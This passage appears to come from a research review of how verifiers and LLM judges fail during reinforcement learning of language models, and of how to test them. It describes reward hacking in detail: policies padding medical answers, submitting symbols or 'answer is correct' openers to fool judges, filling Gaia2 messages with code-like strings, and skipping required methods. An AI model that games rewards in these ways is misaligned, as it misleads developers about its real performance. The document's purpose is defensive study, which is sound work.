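The judge wrongly gave credit in three ways. In 36% of these cases it accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, in 35% it credited something the answer only implied, and in 29% it accepted a related point in place of the exact one. GPT-OSS-120B made about a seventh as many of these errors as GPT-4o-mini, but in nearly the same proportions.

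Some of the strong judge's apparent errors may be the panel's mistakes. On separate sets of graded answers, the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, matched human experts about as well as the individual panel members did. The weak judge did worse than all of them, so panel mistakes are less likely to explain its rising error rate.

### A sound judge with an incomplete rubric

Even a judge that applies a rubric correctly can reward worse answers if the rubric leaves out something important. To test this, Mahmoud and colleagues asked the three panel models to compare the policy's answers before and after training in the medical run with the strong judge. The panel models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it.

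Their ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what changed.

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics help explain this pattern. About 90% of their weight was for including something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, with the largest increase for safety disclaimers. The share of correctness and omission criteria that it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

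Padding an answer can raise its expected reward even when the padding often introduces errors. Suppose an extra paragraph has a 30% chance of meeting a criterion that carries 10% of the weight, and a 50% chance of introducing an error that forfeits a correctness criterion with 4% of the weight. On average, the paragraph gains 3% of the maximum reward and loses 2%, so the policy scores higher by adding it.

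Even without a rubric, the judges were given some criteria. The prompt asked them to rate conciseness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer, so their preference for the original model partly reflects these instructions. The fall in factual correctness is harder to dismiss as a matter of taste. Mahmoud and colleagues also found that answers that met more of the inclusion criteria contained more incorrect claims, but the proportion of claims that were incorrect showed no such link. The answers seem to have contained more errors mainly because they made more claims.

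A stronger judge still helped. In medicine, overall quality fell less than half as much with the strong judge as with the weak one, and in science the difference was even greater. But judges without the rubric preferred the original model in all four runs. The team calls its evidence about the rubric's imbalance correlational because it didn't train a policy on rubrics with a different balance.

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that doesn't require an outside judge. They show the policy the rubric, have it write answers, and measure how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap should close as the policy learns to meet the rubric unprompted. With the weak judge, the gap stopped closing at around the time the panel's scores peaked, so the team could have used it to decide when to stop. With the strong judge, it kept closing until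 the end, even as overall quality declined. This makes sense because the measure compares the policy to answers written to fit the rubric, so it can't detect what the rubric omits.

### Judging a web page without using it

*The Verification Horizon* describes a web-page experiment in which the Qwen Team's judge used checklists averaging 25.9 items per task, covering appearance, content, layout and function. But the judge worked from source code and screenshots, which don't reliably show what happens when someone opens a menu or submits a form.

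This judge did well on one common test, ranking eight models in much the same order as people did, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.91, where 1 is a perfect match. But it agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of individual head-to-head comparisons, which matter more for training because GRPO compares different attempts at the same task. A judge can rank whole models well, since many of its errors average out, and still give a policy poor guidance about which attempt was better.

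Policies raised their scores with such judges by padding their pages with styling and scripting code. Complex code strings also swayed a judge used with Gaia2, a benchmark of assistant tasks. Looking for a programming error in the verifier would not have helped in either case.

The Qwen Team built a judge that scores the page in use. A planning model first writes a complete list of actions, such as clicking buttons, scrolling and filling in forms. A browser carries them out and records the results, and the judge scores frames from the recording along with the source code. When this judge supplied the training reward, code length stayed stable and test scores were higher than with the static judges. The team also used it to select the best of four outputs as examples for fine-tuning, and the model's score in a human evaluation rose from 78 to 84. The human evaluation is useful evidence because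 it doesn't rely on the judge's own scores.

The team argues that the new judge resists padding because its reward is based on the page's behaviour, not its code. That can't be the whole explanation, because the judge still reads the code. Perhaps impressive code counts for less when a recording shows that a button does nothing. The judge also misses any behaviour that the planned actions don't trigger. The planner must choose all its actions in advance, so it can't investigate something odd that appears halfway through. The team rejected a judge that could explore freely because it would cost too much and its mistakes could accumulate from one action to the next.

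### Tasks that no check inside the environment can settle

Sometimes the necessary evidence isn't available to the verifier at all. Write *o*(*y*) for everything that a verifier can observe about an output *y*. Its verdict depends only on that observation, so for any two outputs *y*₁ and *y*₂,

if *o*(*y*₁) = *o*(*y*₂), then *V*(*y*₁) = *V*(*y*₂)

where *V* is the verdict. If *y*₁ is right and *y*₂ is wrong, the verifier must either accept both, which gives a false positive, or reject both, which gives a false negative. Rewriting the verifier can't help unless it also changes what the verifier observes.

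In Terminal Bench's secure-deletion task, for example, the container has no access to the underlying file system, so a verifier inside it can't distinguish secure deletion from ordinary deletion. Zhong and colleagues conclude that such tasks need a redesigned evaluation infrastructure. Because the fixer has no better check to write, no number of hacker-fixer rounds would solve this problem, and access to the verifier's source would give an attacker no advantage.

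Other requirements concern how the agent reached its result. In one task from the audit by Zeng and colleagues, the agent had to capture a program's network traffic and report which addresses the program contacted. The verifier checked the reported addresses but not whether the agent had captured any traffic, and an agent took the addresses from the program's source code instead. A correct report looks the same with either method, so no check of the report could reveal which one the agent used.

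Designers often have a good reason to check only the result. *FACET* (2026), a system for generating command-line tasks, builds verifiers that examine the final state and ignore the exact commands, so that unexpected but correct solutions can pass. But ignoring the commands also discards the evidence needed to check the method when it is part of the task. The Qwen Team tries to recover that evidence by monitoring coding runs.

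Some failures look similar but can be fixed within the verifier. Another task in the audit asked for a script that copies a disk image. The verifier checked that the second file existed and had the same contents as the first, but not that it was an independent copy. The file system records whether two file names refer to the same stored data, so a verifier could check this. A verifier's failure to distinguish right from wrong outcomes doesn't show that a task is unverifiable, because the outcomes may differ in something it didn't check.

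When the available evidence can't show whether a requirement was met, the verifier can at least report that requirement as unchecked. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a coding agent writes verifiers for new tasks. The system first tells the agent what evidence the verifier will have. If none of it bears on a requirement, the agent must declare that requirement unchecked instead of inventing a substitute test. Where the final state does provide evidence, it takes priority over the transcript, because a policy can write that it cancelled a booking without cancelling it. A policy can still earn reward while ignoring an unchecked requirement, but the declaration lets developers exclude the task from training.

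### Would better specifications solve the problem?

One could argue that all these designers failed to specify what they wanted, and that if they had written down and checked every requirement, a policy could have earned the reward only by doing the task. The train puzzles support this view. Their designers wanted a rule that didn't depend on names, and they could state that requirement exactly and test it easily.

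*Veritas*, which includes a library of rules that tasks leave unstated, also provides some support. For example, a customer-service agent that issues a refund may have to ask for confirmation first and report back afterwards, even if the task mentions only the refund. Zhang and colleagues measured how well the generated verifiers agreed with official ones on τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The full system scored 0.787, compared with 0.472 without the rule library, so spelling out the hidden requirements seems to have helped a good deal.

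But the same experiment shows that extra requirements can make a verifier worse. The system also gives the agent nine principles for writing verifiers, such as judging outcomes instead of implementation details and accepting correct answers in unfamiliar forms. When the team removed these principles but kept the rule library, agreement fell to 0.250, below the 0.563 that the same coding agent achieved with no special help. With more rules but less guidance on applying them, the agent wrote more checks and rejected more correct work.

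The full system had a similar problem on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where its verifiers accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. These rejections were errors because the reference solutions are known to be correct, though in other cases a stricter verifier can sometimes be right when the official one is too lenient. Zhang and colleagues found that generated verifiers mostly err by rejecting right answers, while official verifiers more often accept wrong ones.

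Expert review is another way to improve specifications, but it is expensive and still misses flaws. Zhang and colleagues report that 93 developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and discarded 68.3% of them, often because the tests could reject valid solutions. The 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified came from the remainder. A year later, researchers found that 26 of those 500 still had tests that accepted wrong patches.

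The Qwen Team automated part of this review with a model that checks whether a coding task's instructions are clear and whether its tests match them. Some instructions referred to private discussions that the policy couldn't read, and some tests required the policy to reproduce a typing error. Training on the tasks that passed this review improved results on two of three benchmarks and left the third about the same. Filtering tasks this way is a sensible use of limited training time, but it excludes those whose intentions are hardest to state, which developers may still want models to do well.

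A more basic difficulty with rubrics is that an expert can list the facts a good medical answer should include, but not every way an answer might mislead someone. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest giving more weight to errors, adding criteria for specific faults and updating rubrics during training, but they haven't tested these changes. Results from HealthBench hint that the balance of criteria matters. Its rubrics give 22.5% of their weight to correctness and omission, and judges who used them agreed with judges who didn't on 58.5% of the answers they compared, against 27.8% for the training rubrics. However, the policy had not trained on HealthBench's rubrics, and their agreement with overall quality might weaken if it did.

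The Qwen Team argues that no specification can be complete, because people often can't say what they want until they see an output that gets it wrong. The team concludes that sustained training towards an imperfect objective inevitably leads to reward hacking. The first point is persuasive, but the conclusion is too strong, because the theorem the team cites from Skalse and colleagues shows that a harmful change of policy exists, not that training will make it. An incomplete specification can therefore be good enough for a particular training run, but its designers can't tell by reading it, because that also depends on which outputs the policy learns to produce.

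## What can tests of a verifier reveal before training?

A verifier's builders can run it on some outputs and check the verdicts, since they can't tell from reading it how it will judge everything a policy might produce. A synthetic test is an output made up for this purpose, with a known correct verdict. Synthetic tests take little compute because they don't require training a policy, and a single wrong verdict proves that the verifier has a flaw. It is less clear whether good results predict anything about training.

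### More accurate but easier to hack

Rule-based verifiers compare a model's final answer with the known one, using handwritten rules about equivalent forms. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested such verifiers on 8,000 model answers to maths problems, which GPT-4o had labelled right or wrong. When the verifiers accepted an answer, it was right more than 99% of the time, but they recognised only 86% of the right answers on average. Such rules may not recognise, for instance, that "3 hours" and "180 minutes" are the same. The verifiers also missed more right answers when stronger models had written them.

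A language model can recognise more of these equivalents, so the team had a small one review the answers that the rules rejected. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 57.3% on six maths benchmarks when trained with this combination, compared with 55.0% when trained with the rules alone.

The team then fine-tuned a small model as a judge. On answers that the rules had rejected, fine-tuning raised the share of correct answers it recognised from 49% to 62%, and the share of its acceptances that were correct from 68% to 73%. But after about 450 steps of RL training with this judge, its rewards rose far above GPT-4o's assessment of the same policy, and the run eventually collapsed. The policy had learned to submit single symbols or meaningless text, which the judge accepted because it did not check that an output contained an answer.

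The accuracy test missed this weakness because its 8,000 answers were all ordinary attempts at the problems. Huang and colleagues therefore wrote 13 kinds of hostile output, based partly on what the policy had done. Fine-tuning had made the judge more vulnerable to five of the six kinds they highlight. For example, it accepted 35.0% of outputs that opened with an assurance that the answer was correct, up from 21.7% before fine-tuning. Verifiers that gave a verdict without writing out their reasoning accepted at most 1.1% of outputs of any of the six kinds. The team saw no hacking when they trained a policy against a verifier of this type.

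Later work reviewed by Gupta and Joshi found similar weaknesses in much larger judges. Zhao and colleagues submitted single symbols and stock opening phrases in place of answers. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted them 80.6% of the time and GPT-4o 14.6%. Li, Wu and Liu fine-tuned a judge to reject the triggers they had found, which cut the average number of false positives in a training run from 655 to 42. A new search then found other triggers that the hardened judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time.

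In an audit that Gupta and Joshi describe, four configurations of common rule-based maths verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of rewritten correct answers. One verifier also accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more, presumably because it allowed a fixed percentage error. Tests that use only ordinary answers could easily miss this mistake.

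### Fuzzing against a stricter reference

Testers need unusual outputs to find such mistakes. Software engineers use fuzzing for this, feeding a program many strange or malformed inputs to see which ones it mishandles. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies this idea to verifiers. The paper's program takes a task with a known answer and alters a response in a specified way, for example by making it give two contradictory answers. It then runs the response through both the verifier under test and a stricter reference verifier. If only the verifier under test accepts the response, that verifier may be missing a check.

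Ray tried this on three verifiers with deliberate bugs, which graded arithmetic, tool calls (structured requests that a model sends to other software) and short Python functions. They accepted 83%, 87% and 56% of the wrong outputs respectively, while the stricter versions accepted none. These rates are weak evidence about real verifiers, because Ray chose both the bugs and the outputs that would trigger them.

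The more useful experiment added the missing checks one at a time. The arithmetic verifier at first accepted 100 of 120 wrong answers. Requiring a clearly marked final answer cut this to 28, rejecting contradictory final answers made no difference, and comparing numbers more strictly cut it to zero. The Python verifier had accepted printed text as evidence that a function worked. Checking the function's return value instead cut the number of wrong programs it accepted from 55 of 100 to 26, and adding hidden tests cut it to zero. A builder with limited time could use results like these to decide what to fix first. The results depend on the order of the checks, though, because a check that seems useless may only be blocking outputs that an earlier one already caught.

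Ray also tested Math-Verify, an open-source, rule-based verifier included in the 2025 study. It accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. In all ten, the right number appeared somewhere in the text but wasn't marked as the final answer. Whether accepting them is a bug depends on what the task asked for. Fuzzing can find disagreements between two verifiers, but someone still has to decide which verdict is right.

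A verifier can also have a low false positive rate because it can't read the outputs it rejects. In the test, jsonschema, which checks whether data has the required structure, rejected all 80 wrong tool calls, but it couldn't parse any of them. The result therefore doesn't show whether it would catch a wrong call that it could parse. Ray recommends reporting how many outputs a verifier could read and how many it accepted, as well as its false positive rate.

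Finally, Ray let a simple learning algorithm choose among prepared responses to the arithmetic tasks, with the buggy verifier supplying the reward. By the end, its average reward was 0.97, but only 17% of its responses were correct by the stricter standard. This shows that rewards can lead a learner to exploit a flaw, but the prepared responses already included the exploits. Ray did not train a language model, which would have had to produce an exploit itself.

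### Writing wrong patches that pass

Simple alterations are less useful for repairs to a large code repository, where a convincing wrong answer has to be a working program with a subtle fault. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 write patches for SWE-bench Verified that were meant to change the program's behaviour but still pass the existing tests, and ran each patch in the task's own software environment. If every patch failed, the model used the failure logs to try again, for up to three rounds.

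In Rajan's tests, at least one incorrect patch passed on 14 of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, which is the source of the reported 28.5% figure. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) cites this figure as a share of the benchmark's tasks, but the 49 tasks are about a tenth of its 500 and come from only 2 of its 12 repositories. Even if they had been a random sample of the whole benchmark, the 95% interval would run from about 18% to 42%.

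The percentage also depends on how hard the attacker tries. The first round produced passing patches for only 9 tasks, or 18.4%. On R2E-Gym, a larger collection of coding tasks for RL, Rajan allowed one attempt per task and found passing patches for 4 of the 16 tasks that gave a clear result. More attempts would probably have raised both rates. However, the counts assume that Claude followed the instruction to change the program's behaviour, because running the tests confirms only that a patch passes, not that it is wrong.

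Rajan then checked whether models do better on the tasks he had flagged as hackable. Across 134 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, pass rates were 14.1 percentage points higher on the 14 hackable tasks than on the other 35 (95% interval 11.8 to 16.5), after he adjusted for human ratings of difficulty. All 134 submissions attempted the same 49 tasks, so the estimate is less certain than the narrow interval suggests. If the 14 were easier in ways the human ratings missed, adding more submissions would not reveal it. The result fits the idea that weak tests inflate scores, but it doesn't show how many of the extra passes were wrong patches.

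Rajan's attempts to repair the tests show how easily a test can be wrong. He had one model write new tests for 11 of the weaker tasks, and a second model judged that they fixed 10. When he ran eight of the approved tests, six failed on the developer's correct patch. One required a function to do the opposite of its job. He then ran every new test on the correct patch before the second model judged the test, and 65 of 105 failed. With this check and more attempts at writing tests, he repaired 9 of the 11 tasks, although a model still decided whether each new test would catch the wrong patch.

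### Does a leaky test suite get exploited?

Rajan's audit involved no training, and he named a controlled training experiment as the next step. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, ran one on 250 short Python tasks from MBPP. Before training, he sampled 16 solutions per task from the starting model and counted those that passed MBPP's own tests (about three per task) but failed a separate set of about 105 tests. He then trained two groups of models with GRPO for 400 steps, one rewarded by the original tests and the other by the larger set.

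The count before training predicted well where the original tests would reward wrong code during training. Across tasks, the rank correlation between the count and these false positives was 0.80, or 0.79 after Zhang accounted for difficulty. This makes it possible to target repairs at the worst sets of tests. Gupta and Joshi report that fixing the 18 leakiest sets would remove about half of the false positives.

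But the audit didn't predict harm, since held-out accuracy barely changed. Zhang could rule out a loss of more than 0.75 percentage points at the usual confidence level. The mistakes the tests rewarded were ones the starting model already made. The experiment used small models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, so a stronger policy might still learn to exploit the same tests.

Zhang also reviewed all 2,821 rewarded solutions that had failed the larger set of tests in the main experiment, and confirmed that about 48% were wrong. Many of the others had failed because of faults in the larger set. A stricter set of tests can make a verifier look much worse than it is, and tightening the verifier to match those tests would make it reject correct solutions.

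### How a verifier ranks outputs

The tests so far mostly count the wrong outputs that a verifier accepts. With GRPO, it also matters whether the verifier puts rollouts in the right order. Arunkumar and colleagues measure this with selection error, the chance that the verifier prefers the worse of two outputs, with ties counting half. Over all pairs of outputs with different true rewards,

selection error = (pairs in the wrong order + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

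Suppose three outputs have true scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and the verifier gives them 1.0, 1.0 and 0.4. It ties the best output with the middle one and ranks both above the worst. If a tie counts as half an error, the selection error over the three pairs is 0.5/3, or about 0.17.

If these three outputs formed a GRPO group, their true scores would give them advantages of +1.22, 0 and −1.22, but the verifier's scores would give them +0.71, +0.71 and −1.41. Because of the tie, the update would reinforce the middle output as strongly as the best one. A verifier that scored every output 0.3 too low would have a selection error of zero and leave the advantages unchanged.

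Calculating selection error requires true scores, which are rarely available. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore chose a task where a program could calculate them exactly. In this task, a set of access rules allows or blocks a software agent's request based on ten features, such as the user's role and the destination of the data. The model is given the decision and must explain it. There are only 124,416 possible combinations of feature values, so the program can work out which features were enough to determine each decision.

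The true reward depends mainly on two quantities. Precision, *P*, is the share of the cited features that were relevant, and recall, *R*, is the share of a sufficient set of reasons that the explanation included. The reward combines them as

*F* = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

with deductions for excessive length or for stating the wrong decision.

The team then made verifiers with specific weaknesses. The outcome-only verifier checked whether the explanation stated the right decision but ignored the reasons. The sufficiency verifier measured how far the cited features settled the decision but did not check whether any were irrelevant. To test the verifiers before training, the team wrote six kinds of explanation, knowing exactly which features each one cited. These included a faithful explanation, one with half the necessary reasons, and one that cited every feature.

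### What happened in training

Arunkumar and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B against each verifier for 150 steps, using a GRPO-like update with eight rollouts per group. They calculated the true reward throughout but used it for training only in the runs with the exact verifier. Before RL, the model's average true reward was 0.731 on 96 test cases from access rules it had not trained on. Where the table gives two values, they ran the experiment twice.

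| Verifier | Selection error | Steps with no learning signal, of 150 | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 11, 24 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | 0.209 | 68, 51 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | 0.193 | 75 | 0.692 |
| Outcome only | 0.453 | 137 | 0.714 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.192 | 0, 0 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Missing one access rule | 0.066 | 16, 4 | 0.875, 0.840 |
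| Language model extracts the reasons | 0.090 | 26 | 0.865 |

In the first sufficiency run, the verifier's final score was 0.940, while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. With the outcome-only verifier, nearly every explanation stated the right decision, so in 137 of the 150 steps all eight rollouts got the same score and every advantage was zero. The true reward ended close to where it started.

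The verifier with a missing rule scored outputs far too low but did almost no harm, because it still put most of them in the right order. The language-model verifier gave overly generous scores at the start of training, so the team informally expected the policy to hack it. The selection error was evidence against this, and the policy ended up about as good as those trained with the exact verifier. This was a single run, but it is encouraging that testing the verifier was more informative than guessing.

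Misreading 15% of features did substantial damage, although random errors at similar rates were fairly harmless in the earlier experiments. The rates aren't comparable because, with ten features and a 15% chance of misreading each, at least one is misread in about 80% of rollouts (1 − 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.80).

### Why generous verifiers invite padding

Arunkumar and colleagues call a verifier optimistic if it scores outputs above their true reward on average. The sufficiency verifier was optimistic because it gave full marks to any set of features that determined the decision, however many irrelevant features the set included. One explanation from late in training cited eight features, of which only three mattered. Its precision was 3/8 and its true reward was 0.55, but the verifier gave it 1.00.

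Padding can raise the verifier's score when the policy is unsure of the answer. Suppose three features settle a decision and the policy knows two of them but has three candidates for the third. If it guesses one, its explanation is complete only a third of the time. If it cites all three candidates, the explanation is always complete, so the sufficiency verifier gives it full marks. The true reward is slightly higher for guessing, which averages 0.78, than for citing all five features, which scores 0.75 because the two irrelevant features lower precision.

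The policy did learn to pad its explanations with extra features. The average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one sufficiency run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. The explanations became slightly shorter, so monitoring output length would not have revealed the padding. The average also rose, from 6.1 to 7.4, with the recall-only verifier, which also ignored irrelevant features. The medical rubrics rewarded padding for much the same reason.

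A generous verifier is dangerous when it gives too much credit to a kind of bad output that the policy can easily produce, as with the decimal sums. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't cause this problem, because it leaves the advantages unchanged. A verifier that is too strict doesn't usually give the policy an error like this to exploit.

To compare the two directions of error, the team measured damage as the final true reward with the exact verifier minus the final true reward with the flawed one. They fitted

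damage ≈ β × *s* × *u*

where *s* is the selection error and *u* is the share of training steps that gave a learning signal. The constant β was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones, so optimistic verifiers did 2.3 times as much damage for the same *s* and *u*. The adjustment for *u* matters a great deal here. Without it, the sufficiency verifier and the one that misread 15% of features had similar selection errors and did similar damage.

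When the team repeated the experiments with different software, the optimistic verifiers looked worse even without this adjustment. In two matched pairs of runs, the sufficiency verifier lowered true reward by 0.083 and 0.093, while misreading 15% of features lowered it by only 0.018 and 0.012. But the size of the sufficiency verifier's effect did not replicate. The drop averaged 0.218 in the original runs but ranged from 0.017 to 0.096 in ten later ones. The effect was always in the same direction and was more than twice its standard error in seven of the ten. The team tested several explanations for the difference, including numerical precision and the number of trained parameters, but none accounted for it.

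The results also come from models of about 4 billion parameters and one kind of task. The team tried to extend them to 14 real sets of access rules, and selection errors were similar there. But the starting model was already good at explaining these rules, so even the exact verifier gave no learning signal in 85 of 150 steps, and none of the flawed verifiers did measurable damage.

The policy trained on the sufficiency verifier still padded its explanations when tested on these real rules. Yet it had the highest average *F* of the six models compared, because it rarely missed a relevant feature and many of the features it cited happened to be relevant. Even when a reward is calculated exactly, someone has to decide how heavily to penalize padding.

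### Who supplies the test outputs?

These tests can prove that a verifier has a flaw, show which check is missing, and compare two verifiers on the same outputs. Some can also predict part of what happens in training if the test outputs resemble what the policy will produce. Zhang's test outputs did, because they came from the policy itself, which went on making the same mistakes. Arunkumar and colleagues exposed the sufficiency verifier's weakness because they included explanations that cited every feature. If they had tested only faithful and incomplete explanations, the verifier would have looked much better.

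A verifier's selection error therefore depends on the outputs it is tested on. On a different set of access rules, the recall-only verifier's selection error was 0.132 instead of 0.193. The error can shift more as a policy improves. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier, tested outside RL, that correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. They recommend measuring a verifier's errors on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training.

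The outputs a policy will produce during training don't exist beforehand, so testers have to use substitutes. Ray wrote rules for generating them, Rajan had a model write them, and Zhang sampled them from the untrained policy. Huang and colleagues based some of their hostile outputs on exploits that a policy had already found, which required a failed training run. When the same person writes the verifier and its tests, they may overlook the same cases in both.

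## Why do some verifier bugs appear only in real transcripts?

If an author overlooks the same case in both a verifier and its tests, the mistake may first appear in real rollouts.

A test author can also build the verifier's assumptions into the expected verdicts. The Gaia2 benchmark gives an agent a simulated smartphone with 12 apps. Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026), in *GAIA2*, describe a verifier that assumes each task has only one correct set of actions, so an agent that sends the right message through the phone's other messaging app fails. A test that swapped the two apps would not expose this as a mistake, because its author would have labelled the swapped version wrong. The assumption is safe if every task makes clear which app to use, but tests built on it can't show whether every task does.

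### An invented verifier and its tests

In this invented example, a verifier grades maths problems, and the prompt tells the policy to end with its result on a line such as "Answer: 0". The verifier finds the last "Answer:" in the response and compares the number after it with the correct one. Its author tests it on 200 made-up responses, half of them correct, each with exactly one marked answer. The verifier judges all 200 correctly.

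The policy then attempts a problem whose answer is 144, and some of its responses don't look like the author's.

| What the response contains | Number the verifier takes | Verdict | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks 144, then marks 12 while checking a simpler case | 12 | Reject | Accept |
| Marks 96, 120 and 144 without choosing between them | 144 | Accept | Reject |
| Hits the length limit partway through writing 1440 | 144 | Accept | Reject |
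| Marks 144, then quotes the format line from the prompt | 0 | Reject | Accept |

Some of these mistakes would change what the policy learns. The verifier penalises a policy that checks its work or rereads the instructions after answering, so training would discourage both habits. Quoting the prompt can also earn reward. On a problem whose answer is 0, a policy that repeats the format line without solving the problem gets full marks, because the verifier doesn't check where the number came from.

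### Why more of the same tests don't help

The obvious response is to write more tests, but this works only if some of them are of the kind that fails. Sort the possible responses into kinds, and let *e_k* be the share of responses of kind *k* that the verifier misjudges. If that kind makes up a share *s_k* of the synthetic tests and a share *r_k* of the real rollouts, then

error rate in the tests = sum of *s_k* *e_k*

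error rate in training = sum of *r_k* *e_k*

Suppose 10% of real responses have one of the irregularities in the table and the verifier misjudges half of them. Its error rate is then 5% in training but zero in the tests, because *s_k* is zero for every irregular kind. The test error rate stays at zero no matter how many tests the author adds.

The extra tests make the verifier look safer. By the calculation used earlier for failed attacks, 200 correct verdicts put the error rate below 1.5% with 95% confidence, and 2,000 put it below 0.15%. Both bounds hold only for responses like the ones the test author writes.

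Having a language model write the tests doesn't necessarily help either. If its instructions describe a response as reasoning followed by one marked answer, nearly all of the 10,000 responses it writes will probably have just one marked answer.

A fairly small sample of real transcripts would do better. A kind of response that makes up 1% of rollouts has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 300 randomly chosen transcripts (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). But real transcripts don't come with a known correct verdict, so someone has to work out whether the policy succeeded and compare that with the verifier's verdict.

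The responses in the table would not be hard to write by hand, and Ray's fuzzing program already produced responses with contradictory final answers. Once somebody has seen an irregular response, they can turn it into a synthetic test in minutes. Thinking of it beforehand is harder, and real transcripts make that unnecessary.

### Unfamiliar formats and long runs

Models also depart from the expected format in different ways. Froger and colleagues required agents to write a thought and then a single action at each step. Some models kept writing after the action, so the team added custom stopping signals for the Claude, Kimi and Qwen models. Grok-4's service often returned empty responses. A correctly formatted answer may still contain a decimal comma or a typographic minus sign, which looks like a hyphen but is a different character. Someone who types every test example on the same keyboard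 is unlikely to include these characters.

Long runs cause further trouble because the state at each step depends on everything the agent did before. A Gaia2 run can last 200 steps, and it ends early if the agent runs out of time or fills the model's context (the amount of text the model can take in at once). Some tasks have several turns, and their annotators had to plan the later events assuming the agent had acted correctly earlier.

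A planned event might be a friend's reply to an email from the agent. The reply has to identify the email it answers, but in a real run the agent may have sent several emails, or none. Froger and colleagues therefore run the verifier after each turn and continue only if the agent has passed. By then the verifier has matched the agent's actions to the expected ones, which identifies the email the friend should answer. A test that replays only the expected actions would never reveal this problem, because it always contains the expected email and no others.

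Timing causes a similar problem. When a task requires a delay, the agent must act no more than 5 seconds early or 25 seconds late. The simulated clock keeps running while the model generates text, so an outage at the model's provider could make a competent agent late. The team pauses the clock during outages and rate-limit delays.

Even without outages, the time a model takes to generate text can decide whether it passes. GPT-5 with high reasoning effort passed none of the timed tasks under the normal clock, but passed 34.4% when generating text took no simulated time. Froger and colleagues treat the slowness as a real failing, which is reasonable for an assistant that has to act on time. But a made-up list of actions has no generation time unless its author adds some, so testing a verifier with one could easily miss a fault in how the verifier handles delays.

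### How a policy got past Gaia2's judge

Training is another source of unfamiliar outputs. Gaia2 is a useful example because its developers tested the verifier in several ways and also used it to train a policy.

The verifier checks only an agent's write actions, those that change something, such as sending an email. It compares them with a minimal correct sequence from the annotators. The agent must have used the same tools the same number of times, with each action coming after those it depends on. Some details, such as the identifier of the email the agent is answering, must match exactly. For free text, such as the body of a message, a language model judges whether the agent's version is equivalent to the expected one.

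The team tested the verifier on altered versions of the annotators' correct actions. Some alterations should have left the verdict unchanged and others should have turned a pass into a fail, so the team knew the right verdict each time.

When the team used the verifier as the reward in RL, the policy found a weakness in search tasks, such as finding which contact shared the most calendar events with the user. These tasks need only one write action, the message that reports the answer, so the exact checks have almost nothing to compare and the verdict depends on the judge. The policy learned to fill its messages with strings that resembled increasingly complex code. The published example contains no name or other useful information, but the judge accepted it without establishing that it stated an answer.

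Altered copies of correct actions might not include a long block of meaningless code. Altering a correct message might produce one with the wrong name, no name or different wording, but somebody would include meaningless code only if they suspected that the judge might accept it. Froger and colleagues acknowledge that their altered actions "only catch anticipated behaviors" and may not resemble what an agent really does.

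To fix this, the team added a check on the style of the agent's messages, using the same check for every task. The team reports that it stopped the exploit and prevented further reward hacking in follow-up experiments, but gives no figures for how long those experiments ran or how often the policy had cheated before. A style check is a reasonable defense against messages that look nothing like a reply to a user, but it would presumably do less against a fluent message with a wrong answer.

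### Did the tests or the exploit come first?

The published accounts don't establish whether the verifier had passed its tests before the policy found the exploit. *ARE* (2025), an earlier paper on the platform that runs Gaia2, reports that the exploit occurred in early RL experiments with the verifier's initial version. The team added the message check afterwards. Neither paper gives the date of the tests with altered actions. Both cite the exploit when explaining why a verifier needs testing, so the team may well have written the tests in response to it.

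The case shows that a policy in training can produce outputs very unlike altered copies of correct actions, whether the verifier was tested before or after those outputs appeared. It doesn't prove that a tested verifier failed.

The team also checked the verifier on 450 real transcripts, which people had labelled as successes or failures. For comparison, they tested a simpler verifier that gave the same language model, Llama 3.3 70B, all the agent's actions and all the criteria at once.

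| Verifier | Agreement with people | Share of accepted runs that had succeeded | Share of successful runs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Gaia2's verifier | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

These rates imply that about 140 of the 450 runs had succeeded. The language model, used alone, wrongly accepted about 100 of the failures, while Gaia2's verifier accepted only one or two. Real transcripts were useful for choosing between the two designs.

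They are less useful for predicting what happens in training. The 450 transcripts came from agents running on various existing models. Probably none of those models had trained against this verifier, so they would have had no particular tendency to produce outputs that it misjudges. The table also probably describes the repaired verifier, since *ARE* presents the message check as part of the design before giving the results.

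### Honest solutions that nobody had tried

A limited set of examples can also hide the opposite error, where a verifier rejects good work. Someone repairing a verifier needs to know that honest solutions still pass, but can only check the ones they have.

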